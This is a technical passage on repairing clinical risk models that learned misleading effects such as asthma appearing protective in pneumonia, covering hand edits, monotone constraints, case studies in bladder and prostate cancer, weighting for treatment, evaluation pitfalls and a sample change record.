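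One participant worried that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." GAM Changer can't prevent this. Its history shows each change, and the person editing can add a reason, but Wang and colleagues concede that users could still introduce a harmful bias or manipulate predictions on purpose. They call for guidelines on when and how to edit. A hospital can also set its own rules, such as requiring a named cause and a source for every new value and having a second clinician approve the edit.

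Another participant thought it more "objective" to retrain a model until it learned the expected patterns than to edit it by hand. Retraining has a technical advantage, because a manual edit leaves all the other curves unchanged, including any that had adjusted to the faulty effect. But someone still has to decide which patterns to expect, and choosing among many retrained models can hide that decision. Writing down the expected direction and making it a constraint on the fit is more transparent.

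## Refitting with the expected directions built in

A team can set constraints before fitting a model rather than edit the finished model by hand. Each constraint states which way predicted risk may move as a feature increases, and the software finds the best-fitting model that satisfies them all. In a linear model, these are sign constraints, such as a rule that the asthma coefficient may not be negative. For a risk curve, a monotone constraint requires that predicted risk never fall (or never rise) as the feature increases. Both kinds of constraint can come from the clinicians' sheet of expected directions.

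### How software enforces a direction

In logistic regression, the software searches for the coefficients that fit the data best and simply never considers values on the forbidden side of zero. An additive model that stores each curve as a table of bins needs one rule per step. If the values are f1, f2, … fB, a rising curve must satisfy

f1 ≤ f2 ≤ … ≤ fB

Programs that build curves from trees enforce the rule one split at a time. Suppose the program finds that splitting patients at a urea of 30 would improve the fit. It compares the two sides, and if patients with higher urea would get the lower risk, it doesn't make the split. An EBM's curve is the sum of its trees, so if every tree rises, the curve rises too. *Version 0.6.0* (2024), released on GitHub in March, added this option to the EBM software.

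In a neural additive model, requiring a feature's output weight to be positive doesn't ensure that its risk curve rises, because the network behind that weight can still learn a falling curve. One remedy is to keep every weight between the input and the output at zero or above and use activation functions that never decrease. Another is to add a penalty to the training objective wherever the curve falls, which discourages falls but doesn't rule them out.

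With any of these methods, a rule about a single-feature curve doesn't automatically control the pairwise terms that include the same feature.

### Why a wrongly signed coefficient becomes zero

When a logistic regression is refit so that asthma cannot lower the predicted risk, the coefficient for asthma will be zero rather than positive, so asthma will have no effect on the prediction.

The reason is that the loss, the measure of misfit that the software minimises, is convex. If one moves in a straight line from one set of coefficients to another, the loss along the way never exceeds the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Suppose the unconstrained fit gives asthma a coefficient of −0.6, and somebody proposes a model with +0.2 as the best one that obeys the rule. On the line from the proposed model to the unconstrained one, the asthma coefficient reaches zero a quarter of the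 way along. The model at that point also obeys the rule, and

loss at zero ≤ ¾ · (loss of proposed model) + ¼ · (loss of unconstrained model)

The unconstrained model has the lowest loss, so the right-hand side is smaller than the loss of the proposed model. The model with a coefficient of zero therefore fits better than the one with +0.2. The same argument rules out every other positive value, so the constrained coefficient is exactly zero.

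A sign constraint can thus remove a wrong effect, but if the team wants asthma to raise the risk by a certain amount, it still needs to get that amount from outside the training data, as it does for a hand edit.

When several coefficients have the wrong sign, the constraints set at least one of them to zero, and another may then take the expected sign. The rule applies to each step of a curve. A dip in an otherwise rising curve becomes flat, and a curve that falls throughout usually becomes entirely flat, which removes the feature from the model. The proof doesn't apply exactly to boosted trees, but they tend to give the same result because the program rejects every split in the wrong direction.

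### Where the deleted effect goes

A constrained refit adjusts all the other terms to fit the data as well as possible without the forbidden effect, whereas a hand edit leaves them unchanged. After the refit, a related feature may reproduce that effect.

Suppose that, of 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 have asthma, and 90 of these use an inhaler. Another 45 patients use an inhaler for some other reason. In these data, asthma lowers the log-odds of death by 0.6 and inhaler use has no separate effect, so the original model's coefficients are −0.6 for asthma and 0 for inhaler use. If the team requires the asthma coefficient to be at least zero and refits the model, that coefficient rises to 0 and the inhaler coefficient falls to −0.36.

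| Patient | Original model | Asthma effect deleted by hand | Constrained refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and inhaler | 5.7% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Asthma, no inhaler | 5.7% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Inhaler, no asthma | 10.0% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Neither | 10.0% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

The refit has restored part of the protection for most patients with asthma and extended it to 45 people who don't have asthma. The problem remains, because the average predicted risk is still 7.4% for patients with asthma and 9.8% for the rest. A reviewer who looked only at the asthma coefficient would miss this. Comparing the two averages is a quick check after any constrained refit. The team should also plot the unconstrained curves before and after the refit to see which moved.

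If the team also constrained the inhaler coefficient, it would become zero too, and everyone's predicted risk would be 9.6%. Constraints therefore work better on a whole group of related features than on one of them. One clear advantage of the refit over the hand edit is that its predicted deaths still match the 96 that occurred. The hand edit predicts 100 until someone resets the intercept.

Caruana describes the extreme case in Garve's *Monotone models*, a discussion between EBM users and developers that began as a request for constraints. If the data contain two copies of the same feature and the team constrains only one, the model can use the other to undo the constraint, so its predictions don't change at all. Caruana adds that this happens with every learning method, but is easier to see in a readable model.

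One user replied that checking for correlated features is already part of a modeler's job, and several wanted constraints during fitting because they worked in regulated industries. Caruana agreed that constraining the curves during fitting is the best method for someone who needs every feature to be monotone. When the developers added this option, they still advised users to edit curves after fitting in almost all cases, with exceptions for exploratory work and processes known for certain to be monotone, such as some physical systems.

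This advice makes sense for the treatment paradox, where many features may share the same error and a refit can move it into one that nobody is checking. It is less convincing when the faulty effect was noise, because only a refit lets the other curves readjust.

### A bladder cancer model that reversed tumour stage

*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* tests in detail whether constraints can repair reversed effects in a clinical model. The researchers predicted whether bladder cancer that had not reached the muscle would return after treatment. They used data from BOXIT, a British trial that enrolled 472 patients at 51 sites between 2007 and 2012 and examined their bladders with a camera on a fixed schedule. They excluded 37 patients who had less than two years of follow-up and no recurrence. Cancer returned in 153 of the remaining 435 patients.

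The researchers chose seven features for which higher values should never lower the predicted risk: tumour grade, stage, number and diameter, the rate of earlier recurrences, age, and carcinoma in situ (a flat, aggressive growth in the bladder lining). They took the directions from published European risk systems, not from the trial data. They then trained XGBoost, a black-box model made of boosted trees, on 18 features with and without the seven constraints, and used logistic regression for comparison. To see how stable the results were, they split the patients into five parts ten times, which gave 50 rounds of training and testing.

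A direction test checks for reversed effects. For each patient, it moves one feature to the next-worse value that occurs in the data, keeps the other features fixed, and records whether the predicted risk falls. This table gives the results for the unconstrained model. The last column is the rank correlation between a feature's value and its SHAP value. A negative correlation means that, according to SHAP, higher values of the feature tend to lower the predicted risk.

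| Feature made worse | Predicted risk fell | Largest fall, percentage points | SHAP direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 | −0.66 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 | −0.85 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 | −0.78 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 | +0.34 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 | +0.87 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 | +0.84 |
| Rate of earlier recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 | +0.78 |

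Logistic regression had the same problem. Its coefficient was negative for carcinoma in situ in all 50 rounds, for grade in 47 and for stage in 41.

The usual measures did not reveal the reversed effects. The AUC was 0.718 without constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference easily explained by chance. Recalibrating the unconstrained model made its calibration slope exactly 1.00 but left the reversed effects in place. The constrained model had no violations in the direction test, but the constraints guarantee this result, so it is not separate evidence that the model is right.

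In an additive model without pairwise terms, the direction test only requires reading the curve, because moving from one bin to the next changes the log-odds by the same amount for every patient in that bin. Suppose a curve has the values +0.20, +0.50, +0.30 and +0.60 in four bins with 100, 50, 150 and 80 patients. The 80 patients in the last bin can't move to a worse value. Of the other 300, only the 50 in the second bin would have a lower predicted risk after moving, so the violation rate is 17%. The test is most useful for black-box models, models with pairwise terms and models with too many curves to read. It will also flag a suppressor variable whose negative sign is correct.

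### What the bladder model had learned

The reversed stage effect was present in the data. The cancer came back in 45.1% of patients at stage Ta, where the tumour stays in the lining, and in 28.4% at stage T1, where it has grown into the layer beneath. It came back in 18.8% of the 48 patients whose stage was recorded as carcinoma in situ. The unconstrained model therefore described these patients correctly, and its stage effect is a sign error only if the model will guide decisions for which that pattern is misleading.

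The researchers think the most likely cause is that patients with more advanced tumours received more aggressive treatment. They can't confirm this because the trial has no measure of treatment intensity that is independent of severity. They say they have ruled out selection bias because the pattern was present before they excluded any patients, but this check covers only their own exclusions, not entry to the trial. BOXIT took patients at intermediate or high risk, so someone with a Ta tumour probably needed another risk factor to qualify, such as several tumours or earlier recurrences, while a T1 tumour might have been enough by itself. This could make the Ta group unusually prone to recurrence. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the logistic regression adjusted for tumour number and earlier recurrences and still gave stage a negative coefficient in most rounds.

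The expected direction is also less certain than it looks. In earlier work the researchers cite, on patients who received long-term BCG, a treatment that stimulates the immune system in the bladder, the number of tumours and earlier recurrences predicted whether the cancer came back, while stage and grade predicted whether it progressed or killed the patient. A doctor who considers stage T1 worse may mainly be thinking of progression, so a model of recurrence alone could correctly show little or no stage effect.

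The constraints stopped stage from lowering the predicted risk, but did not make it raise the risk by any useful amount. Stage fell to a median importance rank of 17 among the 18 features, grade to 15 and carcinoma in situ to last. The researchers acknowledge that the constraint "silences" these features, but argue that a model with no stage effect is safer than one with a reversed effect if it is used in a clinic that treats patients differently. This is reasonable, although a second British trial showed the same pattern, so the reversed effect might hold in many clinics with similar practice.

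Reducing the features' contributions to zero also doesn't guarantee that their effect is gone, because other features can substitute for them. The researchers removed combined scores that contained stage or carcinoma in situ, since these could have bypassed the constraints. But they kept an unconstrained feature for whether the patient had received any induction treatment, the first course of drugs into the bladder. If doctors gave that treatment more often at higher stages, the feature could carry part of the same protective effect. The direction test would miss this because it changes stage while holding treatment fixed. Comparing the constrained model's average prediction at each actual stage would help to reveal it.

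The error in the effect of the number of tumours is of a different kind. Patients with more tumours did have more recurrences, as expected, but the unconstrained model reversed the effect in 19.7% of tests. With only 435 patients, the trees had probably fitted local fluctuations in the data. Constraints suit this case well because they remove the fluctuations and keep the trend. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows the same behaviour on artificial data, where the constrained model follows the general trend and not the oscillations around it.

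The claim that explanations could not reveal the reversal also needs qualifying, because the SHAP direction for stage was −0.85 and changed to +0.88 under the constraints. A plot of SHAP importance did not show the reversal, and neither stage nor carcinoma in situ was among the ten features in the main plots. But anyone who had plotted SHAP values against stage would have noticed it, as would anyone who had looked at the logistic coefficients or counted recurrences by stage. The direction test is valuable because it makes checking for reversed effects routine.

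The constrained model beat the European risk tables in all 50 rounds, with an average AUC of 0.723 against 0.628. The reported p-value of 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ equals one in 2⁵⁰, the chance of winning 50 fair coin tosses. But the rounds reused the same 435 patients, so they aren't independent, and the p-value overstates the evidence. The researchers calculated that a model with 18 features needs 1,454 patients, and a version with five features did just as well, at 0.727. When they left out groups of sites in turn, the AUC ranged from 0.529 to 0.825. No one has yet tested the model on patients from outside the trial.

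### Constraints that agreed with the data

Constraints had a different effect in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025), which predicted whether men would be alive ten years after surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The data covered 85,432 American patients, about three quarters of whom survived. Five clinicians filled in a survey on how an increase in each feature should change survival, with everything else fixed. After discussing the features on which most of the clinicians agreed, the team chose nine for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival, including age, tumour stage and prostate-specific antigen level.

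XGBoost trained on 68,345 patients still produced erratic curves for stage and antigen level, even in ranges with many patients. Constraining the curves to the expected directions smoothed them and left the AUC unchanged at 0.77. Vallon and colleagues then trained the constrained and unconstrained models on smaller samples, 300 times for each of 18 sample sizes. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 patients. With 300 or more, the two performed similarly, although their predictions for individual patients still differed.

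They also reversed the constraints, forcing predicted survival to rise with stage, age and the other constrained features, and accuracy fell at every sample size. This shows that their data broadly supported the clinicians' expectations, and that the correct constraints mostly removed irregularities. Other teams could run the same check one feature at a time. If the expected direction flattens a curve and the opposite one leaves it almost unchanged, the data contradict the expectation, and the constraint will remove the effect. Equal accuracy isn't enough to tell this case from harmless smoothing, since it occurred in both the bladder and the prostate study.

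Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could tell the two versions apart. They trained constrained and unconstrained models on 400 patients and selected pairs that differed a lot. Six clinicians each looked at 36 patients. For each patient, the clinicians saw two bar charts of SHAP values, one from each type of model, and chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed.

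Overall, the clinicians showed no preference for the constrained model, which followed their profession's expectations. They chose it 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%) and were no more confident when they chose it than when they chose the other model. In the analysis that Vallon and colleagues present as their main result, the odds of choosing the constrained model rose by about a third for each unit of difference between the two charts (p = 0.031), which may mean that clinicians notice large disagreements.

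The format probably explains much of this. A bar chart for one patient shows only one point on each curve, so it can't show a reversed effect, which is a difference between points. For example, a chart showing that stage T2 lowered this patient's predicted survival doesn't show that the model predicts better survival for T3 patients. Clinicians are more likely to catch a reversal by looking at the whole curve.

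### Dropping predictors with the wrong sign

For models built from small data sets, the biostatistician Ewout Steyerberg and colleagues have studied a simpler rule that keeps a predictor only if its coefficient has the expected sign. Feng and colleagues used a version of this rule in their brain injury model, taking the expected signs from a language model's output.

If only one coefficient is wrong, dropping the feature and refitting gives the same model as a sign constraint, because the constraint would have set the coefficient to zero. Both methods therefore let related features absorb the dropped feature's effect, and both remove suppressors that improved the fit. In the earlier example, the two kidney markers had weights of +0.72 and −0.28. Dropping the second marker changes the first weight to +0.50 and reduces the share of the outcome's variance explained from 27.8% to 25%.

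If several coefficients have the wrong sign, a team should drop one feature at a time and refit the model after each. Dropping them all at once may remove a feature whose coefficient would have had the right sign once another was dropped.

Selecting features by sign also biases the coefficients that remain. Suppose a feature's true coefficient is 0.1, where a positive sign is expected, and its estimate varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate will be positive in 84% of samples, and its average in those samples will be 0.129, almost a third too high. A feature with no effect will have the expected sign in half of samples, so the sign check removes only about half of such features. The team still needs to shrink the coefficients or check them in new patients.

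Point scores can include rules about the signs of coefficients from the start. Profitlich and Sonntag note that RiskSLIM, which finds whole-number scores, accepts limits on each coefficient. Limiting asthma to values from 0 to 5, for instance, would prevent it from getting negative points. However, the web page they built for kidney specialists had settings for running time and model size but not for signs, so a specialist who disliked a score had to change the list of features and run the program again.

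Substitution is particularly likely in a score with few features. If the program may use only six features and a sign rule excludes one, the next most useful feature can take its place, and it may well be related to the excluded one. However, the asthma effect in the real pneumonia data was far too small for a whole point, so a score of this kind would probably have left asthma out even without a sign rule.

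### Searching the models that fit almost equally well

A constrained fit returns one model, and the reviewers may dislike it too. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to search all the additive models that fit nearly as well as the best. This collection, called the Rashomon set, contains every set of coefficients w whose loss L(w) is at most a limit θ, such as 1% above the lowest possible loss.

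Their method treats each curve as a table of bins, so that the whole model is a long list of coefficients. Close to the best model w*, the loss rises approximately like a bowl, and the set is the part of the bowl below the limit:

½ · (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − L(w*)

The matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises as the coefficients change, separately and together. The models whose loss stays within the limit approximately fill an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval. It is long in directions where the loss barely changes, such as raising the coefficient of one of two correlated features while lowering the other's. Zhong and colleagues start from this approximation and adjust it until nearly every model inside it meets the limit. The adjustment took between 5 and 18 minutes on three of their data sets, but afterwards a search takes a fraction of a second.

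A clinician can then ask whether the set contains a model in which a certain curve only rises. The software finds the model with this property that is closest to the centre of the ellipsoid and checks whether it lies inside. A clinician can also redraw a curve by hand. If the redrawn model falls outside the set, the software returns the nearest model inside it. The other coefficients may move, as they would in a refit, but the result stays close to the clinician's hand edit.

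In one example, a model of diabetes had a jump in its blood pressure curve at a pressure of about 60. An imagined user asked for a curve that only falls, and the software found one in 0.04 seconds. When the user instead asked to remove the jump by raising the part to its left, the nearest good model still had a small jump. The example only demonstrates the software, which will satisfy a mistaken request as readily as a good one. A falling curve would not be a medically sensible correction, because doctors would usually expect diabetes to be more common among people with high blood pressure.

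The set can also be used to check how strongly the data support an odd feature of a curve. Zhong and colleagues examined a steep dip near 330 in the curve for the P/F ratio, the measure of lung function, in the MIMIC-II intensive care records. Of 10,000 models they drew from the set, 7,012 had the dip, while some of the others had an upward jump in the same place. Only about one patient in 8,000 fell into that bin, so the data provided little evidence about the curve there. This is probably not the dip at 332 caused by filled-in values, which affected most of the patients.

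The size of the margin matters. In the example of the 1,000 patients with and without asthma, the best model has an average loss of 0.3140 per patient. Deleting the asthma effect and resetting the intercept raises the loss by 0.3%, to 0.3151, which is well within a margin of 1%. Replacing the effect with +0.41, the value for an odds ratio of 1.5, raises the loss by 1.1%, just outside the margin. But with 10,000 such patients, deleting the effect would lower the log-likelihood by more than 10 units, and a drop of 1.9 is enough for a conventional test to reject a change to one coefficient. The data would then clearly favour the protective effect, yet the model without it would still be within the 1% margin and count as nearly as good.

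A corrected model's membership in the set therefore shows that the correction reduces accuracy only slightly, but it isn't evidence that the data support the correction. This is still useful when a team faces the treatment paradox, because the team has other reasons for wanting the correction. Zhong and colleagues point out that a person who edits a curve in GAM Changer has no such guarantee about accuracy. Their own method doesn't prevent related features from taking over the deleted effect, and they note that people may struggle to understand so many possible models without a well-designed display.

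### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

All these methods change which effects the model may have, but the training data still record outcomes under the care patients received. If asthma looks protective because asthmatic patients receive intensive care, including that treatment in the model is a more direct remedy.

Loreaux, Yu and colleagues (2022) take a modest step toward this in *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions*. Their neural network uses the first 24 hours of a patient's stay to jointly predict the risk of death in intensive care and the probability that the patient will receive each of 13 treatments, such as ventilation, transfusions and drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained and tested it on 18,335 stays from MIMIC-III.

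The network's AUC was 0.82 for death, and for the treatments it ranged from 0.63 for ventilation to 0.96 for drugs that paralyse the muscles. One group of patients had a low predicted risk of death but a high probability of needing many treatments. Clinicians who reviewed the group recognised them as people recovering from heart surgery. Loreaux and colleagues also compare two men in their eighties who had the same operation and similarly low predicted risks of death. The network predicted that one would need transfusions, fluids and drugs to support his blood pressure, and his stay was the more complicated of the two.

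For an asthmatic patient in the invented hospital described earlier, such a display would read "risk of death 6.5%, probability of intensive care 90%". A doctor could see that the low risk depends on intensive care, and would be less likely to send the patient home on the basis of the 6.5% figure. The display still wouldn't show that the patient's risk without intensive care is 20%. Loreaux and colleagues had not yet tested the display with clinicians.

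Estimating that 20% requires patients who did not receive the treatment. One standard method fits the model only to untreated patients and gives each of them a weight of 1 divided by the probability that someone like them would go untreated. In the invented hospital, 10% of asthmatic patients and 80% of the others stay on the ward:

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 |
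| Patients on the ward | 10 | 720 |
| Weight of each ward patient | 10 | 1.25 |
| Patients they represent | 100 | 900 |
| Deaths on the ward | 2 | about 86 |
| Estimated risk without intensive care | 20% | 12% |

An additive model fitted to the weighted patients would give asthma a contribution of +0.61, compared with −0.49 in the ordinary model. Unlike a constraint, weighting estimates both the direction and the size of the effect, and it can show that the expected direction was wrong.

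This method needs enough untreated patients, though. The estimate for asthma is based on ten patients, and one more death among them would raise it from 20% to 30%. If the hospital sent every asthmatic patient to intensive care, there would be no estimate. The more consistently doctors treat a dangerous condition, the fewer untreated patients there are for estimating its risk.

The weights also correct only for differences that the hospital recorded. Doctors may have left those ten patients on the ward because their pneumonia looked mild. If their risk without intensive care was 8%, compared with 20% for all asthmatic patients, the weighted model would again make asthma look protective. Doctors may also decide on intensive care two days after admission, because the patient has got worse, while a model used at admission has to predict from what they knew then. In that case, the weights have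 to account for how each patient's condition changes from day to day.

A team with detailed treatment records and enough untreated patients should try this method before resorting to deleting the effect. The pneumonia team had no treatments among its features, so it could not have used this method.

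## Testing the corrected model and recording the change

Teams usually test a model on patients whose records they kept out of the training data. This test can mislead a team that has just corrected an effect, because the same doctors treated these patients in the same way as the training patients.

In the invented hospital, 6.5% of asthmatic patients die, and 90% receive intensive care. An ordinary model predicts a 6.5% risk for them, which matches the death rate in held-out patients. A corrected model predicts their risk without intensive care, 20%, so it appears to overestimate their risk threefold. It also appears to rank patients worse. With asthma as the only feature, the ordinary model has an AUC of 0.519, while the corrected model has an AUC of 0.481, which is worse than guessing. Yet the corrected model is the one that shows how dangerous it would be to withhold intensive care.

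Unchanged accuracy doesn't show that a correction was right either, because even a harmful edit to a rare feature barely affects the overall figures.

### Why the AUC barely moves

The AUC compares each patient who died with each patient who survived. Suppose a team removes the asthma effect from the invented pneumonia model and tests the corrected model on 1,000 patients. Of the 100 patients with asthma, 6 died, and of the 900 without asthma, 94 died. The 100 patients who died and the 900 who survived make 90,000 pairs.

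The edit raises asthmatic patients' scores relative to everyone else's, so it can only change the order in pairs with exactly one asthmatic patient. It can only improve the ranking in the 6 × 806 = 4,836 pairs where the asthmatic patient died, and only worsen it in the 94 × 94 = 8,836 pairs where the asthmatic patient survived. If the edit reverses the order in one pair out of ten, about 480 pairs improve and 880 get worse, so the AUC falls by about 400/90,000, or 0.004.

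If only one patient in 100 had asthma, with similar death rates, the AUC would fall by about 0.0004. The edit would still multiply each asthmatic patient's predicted odds of death by 1.8.

### Looking at the patients whose risk changed

A more useful test concentrates on the patients affected by the edit and on the decision the model supports. Suppose the hospital considers home care when the predicted risk is below 6%. A real hospital would probably want a lower threshold, but this one keeps the example simple. The invented test results are:

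| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all 1,000 patients | 0.850 | 0.846 |
| Predicted deaths among 100 patients with asthma (6 died) | 6 | 10 |
| Predicted deaths among 900 others (94 died) | 95 | 90 |
| Patients with asthma below the 6% threshold | 65 | 40 |
| Others below the 6% threshold | 430 | 442 |

The second row checks calibration among asthmatic patients. Six deaths in 100 patients are compatible with a true death rate from about 2% to 13%, so this test can't distinguish the two versions. With 60 deaths among 1,000 asthmatic patients, the range would narrow to about 5% to 8%, and the edited model's 10% would be clearly too high as a forecast under current care. The team should expect this overestimate if treatment caused the sign error.

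At the threshold, the edit would move 25 asthmatic patients from home care to hospital. It would also move 12 patients without asthma from hospital to home care, because they would lose the small positive contribution that centring gave them. The team could avoid this second change by raising the asthma value to +0.067 and leaving everyone else's unchanged. The model would then predict about 106 deaths instead of 100, which may be appropriate if the goal is to estimate risk without intensive care.

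Zhang and colleagues recommend decision curve analysis, which scores a model by its usefulness at a chosen threshold. The score, called net benefit, is

net benefit = (deaths flagged)/n − (survivors flagged)/n · t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients, t is the threshold, and a flagged patient is one the model would keep in hospital. At a threshold of 6%, one flagged death outweighs about 16 unnecessary admissions.

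Suppose that, of the 25 asthmatic patients whom the edit would keep in hospital, one died and 24 survived. Their contribution to the score, before dividing by n, is 1 − 24 × 0.064 = −0.53, so the edit seems to do more harm than good. But all 25 were in hospital when the data were collected. If just one of the survivors would have died at home, the correct calculation is 2 − 23 × 0.064 = +0.53, and the edit seems to do more good than harm. Clinicians should therefore read the charts of everyone whose decision changes, including the 12 patients without asthma, and judge who would have been in danger at home.

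The team should also count these changes by age, sex and ethnicity, since the people affected may differ from the hospital's other patients. If the team gave asthma a positive value, the model would still not raise the predicted risk for patients whose asthma nobody had recorded.

### How an accurate model can harm patients

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes that later tests use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can become more accurate because it harms patients.

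Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with the best chance of surviving six months. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours do worse, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would have benefited most. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind:

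| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups are further apart. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

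They also worked out when a change in AUC indicates harm. Their result covers a model with one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one and whose mix of patients stays the same:

| Patients treated under the model | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
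| Those with a good predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The invented pneumonia hospital doesn't meet these assumptions exactly, but the same reasoning applies. If doctors trusted the uncorrected model and stopped giving asthmatic patients intensive care, the AUC of the model with asthma as its only feature would fall from 0.519 to 0.456. Monitoring would reveal this error only after patients had died.

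Routine updating can bring back the sign error that the team removed. Suppose the corrected model predicts a 20% risk of death for asthmatic patients, and doctors respond by sending all of them to intensive care, so that only 5% die. The model now seems to overestimate their risk fourfold, although it has helped to save lives. A developer who refitted it to the new data would get an asthma effect of −0.77, which is more negative than the original −0.49.

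Calibration has the same limitation. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions, because either the decisions haven't changed or they have changed only where treatment makes no difference. So a loss of calibration is a reason to check what happened to patients, but isn't enough by itself to justify withdrawing the model.

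*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such an error can persist. In its example, a hospital withholds ECMO, which uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients with a predicted survival below 10%. The model puts stem-cell transplant recipients in this group. Their survival may then get worse because they no longer receive ECMO, and nobody will notice if the technology improves enough to help them.

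*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses one possible safeguard, giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. To do this, a hospital would need to record whether the doctor saw the prediction and what treatment followed. It would also need enough patients whose care the model did not influence.

### Evidence that can judge a correction

The best evidence on an asthma correction would come from patients who did not receive the extra treatment. If a trial had randomly assigned pneumonia patients to early intensive care or ordinary care, the team could compare the model's predictions with deaths in the ordinary-care group. With the invented hospital's risks of 20% for asthmatic patients and 12% for others, that group would need about 210 asthmatic patients and 1,900 others to have an 80% chance of showing that asthma raises the risk.

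Without a trial, the team can use the weighted untreated patients described under refitting, with the same reservations about differences that nobody recorded.

The corrected model can also be checked by comparing hospitals that treat asthma differently. Suppose a second hospital has similar patients but sends only half of its asthmatic patients to intensive care, and 12.5% of them die. Its share in intensive care is 40 percentage points lower than the first hospital's 90%, and its death rate is 6 points higher. At the same rate, reducing the share from 50% to zero would add another 7.5 points, giving a risk of 20%, the same as in the corrected model. This calculation assumes that the extra patients sent to intensive care at the first hospital were as ill as the rest and benefited as much. If both hospitals treat the sickest patients first, the estimate will be wrong.

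A test at a hospital with the same treatment practices would add little. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that even good results on outside patients don't guarantee that a model will improve care.

Before using the model, a hospital can run it silently, calculating a risk for each new patient without showing it to doctors. A silent run can reveal that a code is reversed in the live data, that an unexpected number of values are missing, or that the correction would change more decisions than the team had predicted. It can't show whether the correction protects patients, because doctors are still treating them as before.

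Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out whether using the model helps patients. In such a trial, only randomly chosen caregivers see the predictions. Cooper and colleagues proposed a similar design for pneumonia. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is less reliable, since other policies may change at the same time. Where a randomised trial is impossible, smaller clinical studies may be the next best choice.

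None of the editing projects described earlier reports a silent run, a randomised trial or patient outcomes from clinical use of its corrected model. The closest steps are a test of the readmission model on later patients' records and a plan to adapt the childhood sepsis model for a hospital. Other teams may have gone further, but the published case for editing these models still rests mainly on medical reasoning and retrospective tests.

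### Whether editing replaces data with opinion

A sceptic could object that editing a model replaces evidence from thousands of patients with the opinions of whichever clinicians review it. The low agreement among the twelve doctors in Münster partly supports this objection.

One defence of correcting an effect by hand is that the data already reflect doctors' opinions about which patients to treat. This doesn't tell the team what the right value is, so the defence is convincing only if the new value rests on outside evidence. A team that has no such evidence and sets the effect to zero should say that zero is an assumption.

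Two clinicians should each propose a value without seeing the other's. Their agreement would not prove the value correct, since they may have learned the same mistaken rule in medical school. If they disagree, the team can test whether the difference would change decisions about patients. The invented patient's risk is above the 6% threshold whether the asthma contribution is 0 or +0.41, so the patient stays in hospital. If the choice of value changed the decision for many patients, the hospital could switch off the score for people with asthma and leave the decision to their doctors.

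Keeping the old values makes the edit easy to reverse, although reversing it won't undo any harm to patients in the meantime. The team should also give a reason for the edit that somebody could check. "Asthma is dangerous" is too vague, but somebody could test "Asthmatic patients in our data received intensive care more often" against treatment records.

These safeguards let other people see which parts of an edit rest on data and which on judgement, though they don't make the edit objective. Using an unedited model also requires judging that past treatment patterns suit the new decision, but teams rarely record that judgement.

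### A one-page change record

GAM Changer's history stores each edit with a comment, but a hospital also needs a record of the evidence, the tests and the permitted uses. This one covers the invented pneumonia model, and all its entries are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Pneumonia deaths, version 1.1 (replaces 1.0 for home-care decisions) |
| Decision | Which patients can recover at home (predicted risk below 6%) |
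| Change | Asthma "yes" from −0.6 to 0, "no" from +0.067 to 0. Intercept stays at −3.0. No pairwise term includes asthma |
| What looked wrong | Both reviewers expected asthma to raise risk, but the model lowered it (difference −0.67, 95% band −1.1 to −0.2) |
| Suspected cause | Treatment paradox. Asthmatic patients received antibiotics sooner and intensive care more often. The coding matched 50 patients' charts |
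| Source of new value | No suitable study found, so zero is a fallback. Alternative tested: +0.41 (odds ratio 1.5) |
| Example patient | Risk rises from 5.7% to 10.0%, so hospital instead of home. Risk with the alternative value: 14.3% |
| Test patients | 25 of 100 with asthma move from home to hospital, and 12 of 900 others from hospital to home. AUC falls from 0.850 to 0.846 |
| Subgroups | Of the 25, 16 are women and 14 are over 65 |
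| Reviewers | Dr A proposed 0 and Dr B proposed +0.41. Both accept 0 until better evidence is available |
| Do not use for | Forecasting deaths or comparing hospitals. Use version 1.0 |
| Before clinical use | Read the charts of all 37 patients whose decision changed, then run silently for three months |
| How to undo | Restore the asthma values −0.6 and +0.067 |
| Next review | In 12 months, or before any refit. Check the asthma effect again after every refit |

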